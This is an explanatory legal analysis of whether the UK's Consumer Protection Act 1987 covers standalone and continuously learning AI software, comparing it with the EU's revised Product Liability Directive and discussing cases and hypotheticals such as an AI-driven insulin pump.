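# Whether UK product liability law covers AI software and systems that keep learning

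## The Consumer Protection Act 1987 and its difficulty with software, 1985 to 2021

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The main statute in Great Britain is Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* (the 1987 Act), which imposes strict liability, meaning liability for harm that does not depend on proof of carelessness. A separate Order applies the same rules in Northern Ireland. Parliament passed the 1987 Act to implement a European directive of 1985, and neither text contains the word "software".

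As of 6 December 2026, the 1987 Act covers an AI system built into a physical product, such as the driving software in a car. It probably does not cover standalone software, which here means software, including AI systems, that users download or access over the internet and that is not part of a physical object. This is uncertain because the leading cases on the status of software all concern other legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, gave its view on standalone software in July 2026, but its statements do not bind courts. The 1987 text applies until Parliament changes it. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposed in its *Product liability* project that "product" should include software. Comments are open until 14 January 2027, and the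 Commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

### How a claim works

Suppose a robot lawnmower runs over a visitor's foot. The visitor didn't buy the mower, so contract law is of little help, because the quality terms implied into a sale protect the buyer against the seller and hardly anyone else. The visitor could sue in negligence, but would have to prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence will be in the manufacturer's files. Under section 2 of the 1987 Act, the visitor needs to prove the injury, a defect in the mower and a causal link between them. The manufacturer may be liable even if it took all reasonable care.

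All of this applies only to a "product", which section 1(2) defines as "any goods or electricity", including components and raw materials. Section 45 adds that "goods" includes substances, growing crops, things attached to land, and ships, aircraft and vehicles. The word "includes" leaves that list open, but everything on it is physical.

Liability falls on the producer (usually the manufacturer), on any business that presents itself as the producer by putting its own brand on the product, and on whoever imported the product into the United Kingdom to supply it commercially. A shop is liable only if the injured person cannot reasonably identify those businesses, asks the shop within a reasonable time to identify them, and is told neither who they are nor who supplied the shop. Where several businesses are liable, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them. Under section 7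 of the 1987 Act, a business cannot exclude or limit this liability by a contract term or notice. That would matter a good deal if the regime covered standalone software, because software licences commonly contain many disclaimers.

A product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". This entitled expectations test depends on what the public has a right to expect, which may be more or less than a particular user did expect. The court considers all the circumstances, and section 3 lists the product's marketing, instructions and warnings, what people might reasonably be expected to do with it, and when its producer supplied it. A safer model released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

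The defendant can then try to prove one of the defences in section 4. One is that the defect did not exist at the relevant time, which for a producer is when it supplied the product to someone else. This mostly disposes of complaints about wear or later tampering in a product such as a kettle, but it is harder to apply to software that has changed since supply. Another is the development risks defence, which protects the defendant unless, given the state of science and technology at the relevant time, a maker of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The directive has no equivalent of the words "might be expected", and the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice, arguing that they reintroduced a test of reasonable care. The court dismissed the action in 1997, in *Commission v United Kingdom*, partly because no British court had applied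 the section that way. The Act also protects a defendant whose product was defective because it complied with a legal requirement, one who never supplied the product, and most people who supplied it outside any business. A component maker has a defence if the defect in the finished product was wholly due to that product's design or to its producer's instructions.

The Act covers death, personal injury, and loss of or damage to property that is ordinarily for private use and that the claimant mainly used privately. It excludes purely financial loss, the cost of the defective product itself, and damage to a larger product supplied with the defective one inside it. If a faulty battery destroys the phone it came in, the claimant cannot recover for the phone but may recover for a sofa that burned with it. Property claims of £275 or less fail, but that amount is not deducted from larger claims,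 so a claimant with £300 of damage recovers £300.

Section 11A of the Limitation Act 1980 sets the time limits in England and Wales, and Scotland has equivalent rules. A claimant has three years from the damage or, if later, from when they knew or should have known the essential facts. In personal injury cases a court can set aside that limit, but not the long-stop, which extinguishes the claim ten years after the relevant time, even if nobody has yet been hurt. If a manufacturer delivered a lawnmower to a wholesaler in March 2018, someone injured by it in April 2028 has no claim against the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, however recently the shop sold it.

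### How courts have applied the defect test

Much of the case law concerns medical products. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection but, for part of the period, had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He refused to consider whether the service could have avoided the problem, because that would have made liability depend on fault, which the regime was meant to avoid. The development risks defence also failed, because the service knew of the risk even though it could not tell which bags were infected.

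Later judges have been less strict with producers. *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) concerned an artificial hip whose steel stem fractured about three years after surgery. Mr Justice Hickinbottom reasoned that no medical product is absolutely safe, and held that a court could consider a product's benefits alongside its risks, whether a safer design was practicable, regulatory approval and the warnings given to surgeons. He found that the hip was not defective. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018) Mrs Justice Andrews took the same flexible approach to claims by about 300 patients with metal-on-metal hips, which can shed debris into the surrounding tissue. She assessed the level of safety the public could expect at the date of supply, but allowed later evidence on whether the hips had met it. The patients lost because they had not proved that the hips carried a materially greater risk of early failure than the conventional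 alternatives.

The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish appeal about another metal-on-metal hip. Mr Hastings relied on early figures for repeat surgery and on notices from a manufacturer and the regulator. Fuller statistical analysis undermined those figures, and the burden of proof remained with him. Someone injured by an AI-driven machine may well face a similar dispute over failure rates, and another over whether the court should compare a driverless car, for example, with a human driver or with the best rival system.

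### The cases on software and information

*Hastings* and its predecessors all involved objects that were plainly products. For software, lawyers have had to rely on cases from sales and agency law. Crown Office Chambers' *How will the new era of driverless vehicles impact the law* (2021) called those cases the best available authorities and likely to be persuasive under the 1987 Act. It reported a general consensus that the Act covers software on a disk or USB stick but not an internet download or update.

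The distinction goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1996 decision in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Limited*. The council had contracted with International Computers (ICL) for a system to help collect the community charge, a local tax of the time. Faulty software overstated the local population, so the council set the charge too low and lost revenue. The trial judge awarded £1,314,846, according to Lord Justice Nourse's summary, reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Systems Supply*. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but upheld ICL's liability for breach of contract.

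One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, also considered whether the program was "goods" under the Sale of Goods Act 1979 and a related Act of 1982. He reasoned that a disk is goods, so someone who sells a disk carrying a defective program has sold defective goods, just as a car repair manual with wrong instructions is a defective manual. In his view, the program by itself is not goods. ICL's employee had loaded the program onto the council's computer and kept the disk, so on this reasoning ICL had transferred no goods. The result did not depend on these remarks, so they are obiter, which makes them persuasive but not binding on later courts. Brexit does not affect their weight, because the legislation and the reasoning were domestic. The 1987 Act could not have helped the council even if ICL had transferred the disk, because the council's loss was purely financial.

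*Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* raised the question more directly. Computer Associates sold a program that large organisations such as banks use to install other software across their systems. Customers downloaded it, usually under a perpetual licence. The Software Incubator promoted the program in the UK and Ireland as Computer Associates' agent from March 2013 until Computer Associates ended the agreement that October. The agent then claimed compensation under the Commercial Agents (Council Directive) Regulations 1993, which protect only those who negotiate "the sale or purchase of goods".

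In *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates UK Ltd* (2016), Judge Waksman, sitting in the High Court, found for the agent and awarded £475,000 in compensation under the Regulations. He thought that the way a program is delivered does not change its nature, just as ordinary cargo is the same whether it travels by rail or by sea. The Court of Appeal reversed him in *Computer Associates UK Ltd v The Software Incubator Ltd* (2018). Lady Justice Gloster relied on *St Albans*, on a 2014 decision that an electronic database was intangible property and not goods, and on Scottish, Australian and European authority to similar effect. She did so reluctantly, admitting that the distinction between tangible and intangible property "seems artificial in the modern age". A commentator on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) concluded that the ruling had made courts even less likely to treat software as a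 product under the 1987 Act.

The agent appealed to the Supreme Court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in May 2019. In *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates (UK) Ltd* (2021), the Court of Justice held that "goods" are products that have a monetary value and can be the subject of commercial transactions, and that software meets this definition whatever the medium. It treated a download as functionally equivalent to a disk. Supplying software by download, for a fee and with a perpetual licence, can therefore be a "sale of goods" under the directive on commercial agents.

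The ruling may be of limited help to an injured person in a British court. Mishcon de Reya's *Good news for resellers, bad news for developers* (2021) notes that the timing of the Supreme Court's reference mattered under the Withdrawal Agreement. Because the court made the reference before the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the ruling is binding in the United Kingdom and displaces the Court of Appeal's reading of the agency rules. But it does not interpret the product liability directive, so a court interpreting the 1987 Act may consider its reasoning but need not follow it. Courts can also still use the older English authorities on "goods" for statutes outside agency law. The facts of the case limit the ruling further, because an AI system that people use through a website, free or by monthly subscription, involves no perpetual licence and often no copy for the customer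 to own.

*VI v Krone* (2021) is the only one of these rulings that interpreted the product liability directive itself, and it did not involve computers. An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbalist's column that recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and leaving it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was in the nature of a service and its inaccuracy did not affect the safety of the printed paper as an object. The reference came from Austria and the judgment was given in June 2021, after the transition period, so UK courts may have regard to *Krone* but are not bound by it. It is still likely to carry weight, because the 1987 Act implemented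 the same directive.

Sir Iain Glidewell regarded a car manual with wrong instructions as defective, but in *Krone* the Court of Justice refused to say the same of a newspaper. The statutes' different purposes, quality in one case and safety in the other, may be enough to reconcile the two views. *Krone* still gives a defendant some basis for arguing that even a disk is not unsafe merely because of what is on it. The natural reply is that software acts, whereas a newspaper column only informs. A program that controls an insulin pump delivers the dose itself, but a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose leaves the user to take it, which makes it much closer to the horseradish column.

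### Is standalone software "goods"?

The case for including software begins with section 1(1) of the 1987 Act, which still requires courts to read Part 1 in the light of its aim of complying with the 1985 directive. Parliament kept that instruction when it amended the subsection for Brexit. The directive applies to "all movables", arguably a wider phrase than the Act's "goods". In 1988 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the directive did apply to software, although the Commission's opinion does not bind a court. A faulty program can cause the same injury whether it was supplied on a disk or downloaded, and it is hard to see why a regime for compensating injuries should treat the two differently.

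Some of the best arguments for treating software as a product come from the Court of Appeal judgment that went the other way. The court accepted that a backup disk of the same program would have been tangible property, and found it illogical that the agent's rights should depend on whether a customer had asked for one. Lady Justice Gloster could find no coherent explanation of why gas and electricity, which an earlier case had treated as goods, were more tangible than software. One of her reasons for keeping the traditional meaning of goods was that commercial parties did not need protection enough to justify a new approach, but that reason loses its force under the 1987 Act, which exists largely for people who do need protection.

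However, the Act's wording counts against including software. Parliament defined a product as "any goods or electricity", which suggests that it did not think "goods" included electricity and that it named the one intangible it wanted to cover. A court that read software into the same phrase would be adding a second intangible. English judges have also long used "goods" to mean tangible things in many settings, and businesses have arranged their contracts and insurance accordingly.

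In the Consumer Rights Act 2015, Parliament defined goods as "tangible moveable items" and created a separate category, digital content, with its own rights, instead of widening "goods" to include software. Before then, it was uncertain whether the Sale of Goods Act covered software. *Consumer rights in digital products*, a report published by the UK government, cited a computer magazine that regularly warned readers that it might not. The 2015 Act gave consumers contractual rights against the trader who supplied the digital content, but gave bystanders no comparable rights. The Court of Appeal concluded from this history, and from legislation in Australia and New Zealand that expressly extended "goods" to software, that reform was a matter for legislators.

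The court's worries about side effects apply less to the 1987 Act. It feared that treating software as goods might give customers new property rights in a supplier's insolvency, or even enlarge the law of theft. A wide reading of "product" confined to Part 1 of the Act would do neither. Even so, the argument from the wording and from Parliament's later choices seems stronger, particularly for a trial judge, who would be reluctant to depart from such a consistent line of authority. The Supreme Court would be freer to do so, and the 2021 agency ruling would give it a respectable reason.

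### Why the same code may be covered in one form and not another

If a carmaker installs a navigation program at the factory and an error in it steers drivers the wrong way down a motorway slip road, the court does not need to decide whether the software itself is goods. The car is plainly goods, the public is entitled to expect it not to direct its driver into oncoming traffic, and the carmaker is liable for the car as a whole. Legal 500 similarly states that software can fall within the definition of a product when it is part of a tangible item, whereas services cannot.

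If a company sells the program on a USB stick, it has supplied a physical object, and on the *St Albans* reasoning the faulty code makes that object defective, although *Krone* raises doubt about this. If the driver downloads the program to a phone, the only physical object is the phone, which the software company neither made nor supplied. The phone's manufacturer supplied it without the faulty program. The driver's injury has an obvious cause, but nothing here is clearly a defective product under the 1987 Act. A program that runs on a remote server is even harder to treat as a product, because the driver receives only its output.

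The developer's liability is uncertain even when the software is installed at the factory. The 1987 Act treats a component as a product, so the maker of a faulty brake disc is liable alongside the carmaker. But the component must be "goods". If the developer sent its code to the carmaker over the internet, it can argue that it never supplied a product, and the injured person may have a strict liability claim only against the carmaker.

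## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2022 to 2026

The English cases left it to Parliament to say whether software is a product. Parliament has not yet done so, but the EU has. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 1985 directive. After two years of negotiation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853 and here the revised Directive. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but it covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, so as of 6 December 2026 it does not yet apply to any product.

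A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and an injured person sues under the national law. The numbered articles are binding. The recitals before them give the legislators' reasons, and a court can use them to interpret an article but not to override it. Several of the Directive's statements about AI appear only in the recitals.

### Software, online services and free code

Article 4 of the revised Directive defines a product as "all movables", including electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the user as a subscription service. The rules cover anything a business supplies commercially, including a chatbot it offers free of charge.

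Under recital 13, information does not count as a product, and this exclusion covers the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". The Austrian newspaper that printed the wrong horseradish advice would therefore still win its case. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is harder to classify, because the program is a product but the harm comes from the text it generates. The developer would argue that text is information whatever produced it, and the claimant would answer that the defect is in the system. The claimant seems to have the better argument, since under recital 13 one reason for covering software is its capacity to cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot generates its answers when it is executed. But the Directive's articles do not settle the point.

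Article 2 excludes free and open-source software, meaning code that anyone may use, change and redistribute, if its developers work outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such code into its own product is still liable for defects in it. The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

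The directive still excludes services as such, except for a "related service", which is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A related service counts as a component of the product, so a carmaker that provides or authorises the traffic feed is responsible for errors in it. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may still be defective.

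### Who is liable, and for what damage

The directive makes manufacturers liable, and recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, even if the component is intangible. This removes the doubt under the 1987 Act about whether a developer who sends code to a carmaker over the internet is liable. A carmaker may agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small software company, but the injured person can still sue both.

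If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs and dispatches goods for others. A distributor is still liable only as a last resort, but now has a fixed deadline of one month to identify one of these businesses or its own supplier. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads the average consumer to believe it is the seller or controls the seller, which could matter for app stores.

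Article 6 of the revised Directive extends compensation to medically recognised psychological injury and to the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Someone who can restore the data from a backup at no cost usually has no loss to claim for. Property claims have no minimum value. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves, so a person has no claim under the Directive if an AI system wrongly refuses them a loan.

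### Defects that appear after sale

Under Article 7, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release, but that ability does not in itself make the product defective. According to recital 32, the public may expect manufacturers to design software so that it does not develop hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

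The more radical change is the concept of "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates, directly or through another business. Control also covers changes by others that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in January 2027. In May 2029 it sends an update that makes the mower slower to recognise feet, and in June the mower injures a visitor. The company could still update the mower then, so the mower was still within its control.

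The court normally judges a product's safety as of when it reached the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, Article 7 moves the date to when that control ends. The lawnmower was still under the company's control when it injured the visitor. Article 7 does not expressly cover this situation, but the natural reading is that the court judges the mower as it was at the time of the accident.

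The company might then argue that the mower was safe when sold and that the defect arose later. Article 11 of the revised Directive allows that defence in general, but not where the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification, meaning a change after supply large enough for the law to treat the product as new

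The company would also be liable if the mower had become unsafe because the company sent no update. For example, someone might discover in 2028 a new way for strangers to take over the steering, and the company might never fix the weakness. Recital 51 states that the Directive imposes no duty to provide updates, but the company would still be liable for injuries that a necessary update would have prevented. The hacker's part in the accident would not reduce that liability. If the company supplied the fix and the owner did not install it, however, recital 51 treats that failure as outside the company's control. An injured visitor may then have no claim against the company if the weakness arose only after sale, even though the visitor had no say in whether the update was installed.

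It is less clear when control ends. Under the definition, a manufacturer has control if it is able to send updates, even if it no longer does. A manufacturer that announces the end of support but can still update its machines has therefore arguably kept both control and the liability that comes with it.

### When learning makes a new product

Under Recital 40, the continuous learning of an AI system can amount to a substantial modification, and the law then treats the product as reaching the market again when the change occurs. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, Article 4 requires that the change alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

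A manufacturer that foresaw the learning in its risk assessment may therefore be able to argue that there was no substantial modification. This would not defeat the claim over the lawnmower, because the rule on software within the manufacturer's control applies anyway. It would matter for the long-stop, which restarts only after a substantial modification. A modification through learning is also harder to date than an update with a release date, because a system that adjusts a little every day may become a different product gradually.

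A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This may be difficult if the business has retrained an AI model and the change has spread through the whole system.

### Disclosure and the presumptions

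The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but Articles 9 and 10 make it lighter. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, and according to recital 42 the defendant may have to compile new documents. Defendants can also seek evidence from claimants.

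Article 10 then creates several rebuttable presumptions, facts that the court takes as proved unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should have disclosed
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes

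Under recital 46, a product breaches safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. The court also presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

The most disputed presumption is in Article 10(4). It applies where the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely but, despite disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity. The claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but need not prove them or explain how the AI system works.

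Industry's main objection is that this effectively reverses the burden of proof, because almost any AI system is complex and a developer may be unable to prove why its model behaved as it did. Under the text, the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the defendant can contest every element, including the claimed difficulties of proof. Neither safeguard fully resolves the problem of a model that its own developer cannot explain. But it seems fairer to place that uncertainty on the developer, who chose to release the model, than on a passer-by. CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK* also reports a wide expectation that claims will increase, insurance will cost more and consumers will ultimately pay. The reply is that injured people already bear the cost when they cannot prove a claim, and higher prices would at least spread it.

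Consumer organisations wanted the EU to go further and explicitly reverse the burden of proof. They argue that claimants have little evidence beyond their injury and perhaps a damaged machine, because the manufacturer holds the logs and test results and employs the engineers. The European Parliament and Council accepted that imbalance as the reason for the presumptions but refused a general reversal, because manufacturers are already liable without fault.

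The presumption in Article 10(4) may not help consumers in common law systems. In civil cases in Northern Ireland, as in England, a claimant needs to show only that something is more likely than not. If "likely" in Article 10(4) means the same, anyone who satisfies it has already proved the point without the presumption. It would help only if courts accept a lower probability. The presumptions for undisclosed evidence and broken safety rules do not have this problem and may be more useful in such courts.

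### The development risks defence and the time limits

The revised Directive keeps the development risks defence. The test is objective and, under recital 52, depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the particular company knew. The period over which that knowledge is assessed may now be longer. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the word "or" does not let a manufacturer choose the earlier date. On that reading, a developer loses the defence if the defect became discoverable while it could still send a repair.

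Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or introduce new exclusions for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

The three-year time limit and the ten-year long-stop also remain, but the long-stop becomes 25 years if the symptoms of an injury were slow to emerge. The Commission had proposed 15 years for those injuries. A minor update does not restart the ten years, so the rules on control keep the manufacturer responsible for its updates only until the long-stop expires. If a manufacturer puts a robot on the market in January 2027 and sends it a faulty but minor update in 2036, someone whom the robot injures in March 2037 is too late to claim.

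### The start date and the national laws

The revised directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover those from before that date. Neither covered a product released on 9 December. In May 2026 the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that substantially modifying one after the start date may bring it under the revised directive.

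Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the Directive. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven states, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some states will probably miss the deadline. In those countries a claimant cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

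National laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where it allows this. But Finland and Sweden have drafted the "excessive difficulties" condition in less demanding language, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may encourage claimants to sue in the most favourable country.

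In September 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion measure for fault-based claims. It would have helped people sue the users of AI systems as well as their developers, including over harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI.

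### Northern Ireland and British exporters

A British company that sells a product in the EU will be subject to the new rules there, wherever it wrote the software. The rules do not protect someone in Liverpool who is hurt by a product bought there, even if an identical product in Lyon would give rise to a claim.

CMS concludes that Northern Ireland, unlike Great Britain, must adopt the revised Directive, and the official documents confirm this. The 1985 directive still applies there under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU law on goods in force in Northern Ireland to avoid a hard border with Ireland. Article 13(3) of the Framework extends that to a replacement. The Assembly in Belfast had one chance to object, through the Stormont Brake, a procedure that needs the support of 30 members from at least two parties.

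The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) found that the revised Directive differed significantly from the old one, but would not have the significant and lasting harmful effect on everyday life that the Stormont Brake requires. The committee received no responses to its public survey. The Assembly's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* page records that the Speaker received no notification to use the brake, and that the scrutiny period ended on 18 January 2025.

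The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) states that the new rules will apply to products that reach the Northern Ireland market on or after 9 December 2026, and mentions software and AI among the changes. The implementing legislation has to come from Westminster, and CMS expects it to be a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation made by ministers. If no implementing legislation is in force by then, Northern Ireland's courts will have to interpret the existing 1987 Order in line with the revised Directive as far as the Order's wording permits.

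Once the new rules are in force, a person injured by a downloaded health app in Belfast will not have to argue about whether software is "goods", but a person injured by the same app in Liverpool still will. The Department for Business and Trade said in December 2024 that the law in Great Britain also needed updating for new technology, that it would consider doing this across the United Kingdom, and that the change would require an Act of Parliament.

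## Updates and learning systems under the present law: the debate from July 2025 to July 2026

The question of defective software came up in Britain well before the EU revised its Directive. During an earlier project on automated vehicles, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether to review how the 1987 Act applies to vehicle software. Of 87 respondents, 53 said yes, according to Oxford Law Blogs, but the two Commissions thought any review should cover software generally. On 31 July 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of product liability and published a discussion paper on AI.

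### Autonomy, opacity and "liability gaps"

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) surveys legal problems and proposes no reforms. It traces many of the problems to the autonomy and adaptiveness of modern AI. Autonomy is the ability to pursue an objective with little or no human control, and adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so produce different outputs over time. Because an AI system is not a legal person, a claimant cannot sue it and has to find a person or company to hold responsible. The Commission's central concern is that sometimes there will be no such person or company, which would leave what it calls "liability gaps".

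One of its examples is a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The robot's makers designed it to recognise people, tested it thoroughly and never saw it hurt anyone, and no one can discover why it injured the infant. If the family sued in negligence, the makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Commission sees a difficulty with that argument, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and so can a harm whose exact mechanism nobody predicted. But makers who took every reasonable precaution have not been careless, so the family may still lose. The Commission adds that such a gap in liability is not necessarily a fault in the law, since people already suffer harm for which nobody is liable.

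The Commission discusses the robot only under negligence. Under the 1987 Act the robot is goods, and careful testing is not a defence. The public is surely entitled to expect a cleaning robot not to injure a baby, so strict liability probably fills this gap.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many companies contribute to one system. The Commission describes a medical diagnosis tool for which one company trains a general-purpose (foundation) model, another adapts it to the task, a third helps prepare the data and a fourth writes the surrounding software. It is unclear which of them owes the patient a duty of care. The Commission is more hopeful about product liability. It points out that the 1980s regime was partly a response to producers who were remote from users, and that one of its purposes was to place liability on the businesses best able to reduce harm and insure against it.

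The Commission is less hopeful about evidence. Developers keep the details of their models secret, and even experts with full access often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. A claimant may need to hire expensive experts, who may be unable to get the data they need because it is a trade secret.

The Law Commission called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in the terms of reference for its product liability review, published in December 2025. It said it would consider whether "product" should include downloaded software, how the law should treat products modified by their producer or someone else, whether the long-stop suits products that receive repeated updates, and whether opaque AI makes the claimant's burden too heavy. It also noted that, because courts assess defects as of the time of supply, "latent defects may arise in emerging technologies for which no claims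 are available".

### An insulin pump whose dosing goes wrong

Suppose a company supplies an insulin pump to a distributor in March 2024. The pump reads the wearer's blood sugar from a sensor, and a built-in AI program decides how much insulin to deliver. In November 2026 the pump delivers far too much, and the wearer loses consciousness, falls and suffers a head injury.

The pump counts as goods, so the 1987 Act applies, and the company is the producer of the whole pump, including its software. A court would judge the pump's safety as of March 2024, and the long-stop would extinguish any claim against the company under the Act in March 2034. If the company proves that the defect did not exist in March 2024, it has a complete defence.

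The simplest case is a defect that existed at supply. Perhaps the program always doubled the next dose after briefly losing the sensor's signal. The wearer should win, even though the defect did no harm for more than two years. The development risks defence is unlikely to help the company, because a tester could have found the error by disconnecting the sensor.

That defence is more useful against a weakness that nobody knew how to find in March 2024. If researchers publish a way to detect it in 2025, the company can still rely on the defence because the weakness was undiscoverable when it supplied the pump, even if it could have repaired every pump remotely within a week. The revised Directive probably removes that protection while the manufacturer can still send updates. Under the 1987 Act, the wearer would have to sue in negligence instead and show that the company was careless in not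 sending the repair.

If the original program was safe and the company introduced the flaw in an update sent over the internet in June 2026, the company can show that the defect did not exist in March 2024. The wearer could answer that the update is a separate product, supplied in June 2026, but an internet download is probably not goods. The company also did not supply the pump again, since the pump never left the wearer's possession. The result would be different if the company had sent a new circuit board carrying the faulty program, because the board is goods. It might also be different if the company had posted the wearer a USB stick containing the update, but probably not if an engineer had installed the update and taken the stick away, as happened with the disk in *St Albans*.

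Oddly, the company that wrote the faulty code and put it into the pump is better protected than if it had made the same mistake before supplying the pump. The wearer's best argument is probably that the pump was unsafe from the beginning because nothing in it limited the damage a bad update could do. A court might accept that the public is entitled to expect a fixed maximum dose in a device that can kill. But the argument fails if the overdose was within any sensible maximum.

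In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, asked whether the long-stop's ten years run from the supply of the original product or from the release of the update. On the present wording they probably run from the original supply, for the same reason that the update is not a new product. If the company sent a faulty update in February 2034 and it injured someone that April, the claim under the Act would already have expired. Osborne Clarke is also concerned that regular updates make it difficult to identify a single moment of supply. For a physical pump that moment is clear enough, but it is too early to help a wearer injured by such a late update.

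The change might also come from outside the company. The pump could send its readings to a model that another business runs on its own servers, and that business could alter the model in August 2026 without considering insulin. That business is unlikely to be liable under the 1987 Act, because the pump receives only the model's outputs and so the business has probably supplied no product. The pump company is still a producer, but will say that the pump was safe with the model as it stood in March 2024. The wearer has a stronger reply in this case, because a pump controlled by a remote model that the pump company cannot inspect or keep to a fixed version was arguably unsafe by design when it was supplied, however well the model worked then.

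APIL feared that an update might modify a product so substantially that the original producer no longer bore the risk. The 1987 Act has no rule on substantial modification, but its defence for defects that arise after the product is supplied can have much the same effect. The Act may then make nobody else liable in the producer's place.

The pump may also become unsafe without anyone changing its software. Suppose it adjusts its doses to each wearer. During a long infection that raises the wearer's blood sugar, it learns to give more insulin, and it continues to do so after the wearer recovers. The company will argue that the pump had not learned this when it was supplied and would have dosed correctly then. But the company supplied the pump with this method of learning and no check on it. A car whose brake pads will crumble within a month is defective at delivery, even though the brakes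 work that day. On this view the wearer has a better case than after a faulty update, because the only thing added after supply was the wearer's own data, which the pump was meant to learn from.

The company might then rely on the development risks defence and argue that no test in 2024 could have predicted what the program would learn from this person. *A v National Blood Authority* makes that argument difficult, because the defence failed there once the general risk was known, even though the blood service could not identify the infected bags. A company that knows learning systems sometimes drift is in a similar position. The Law Commission comes close to this point when it discusses negligence and says that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected".

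The ten-year long-stop is harsh on people harmed by products that learn gradually. Few people will wear the same pump for ten years, but the long-stop would bar a claim over a heating system that first learns to do something dangerous in its eleventh year.

### The same program as an app

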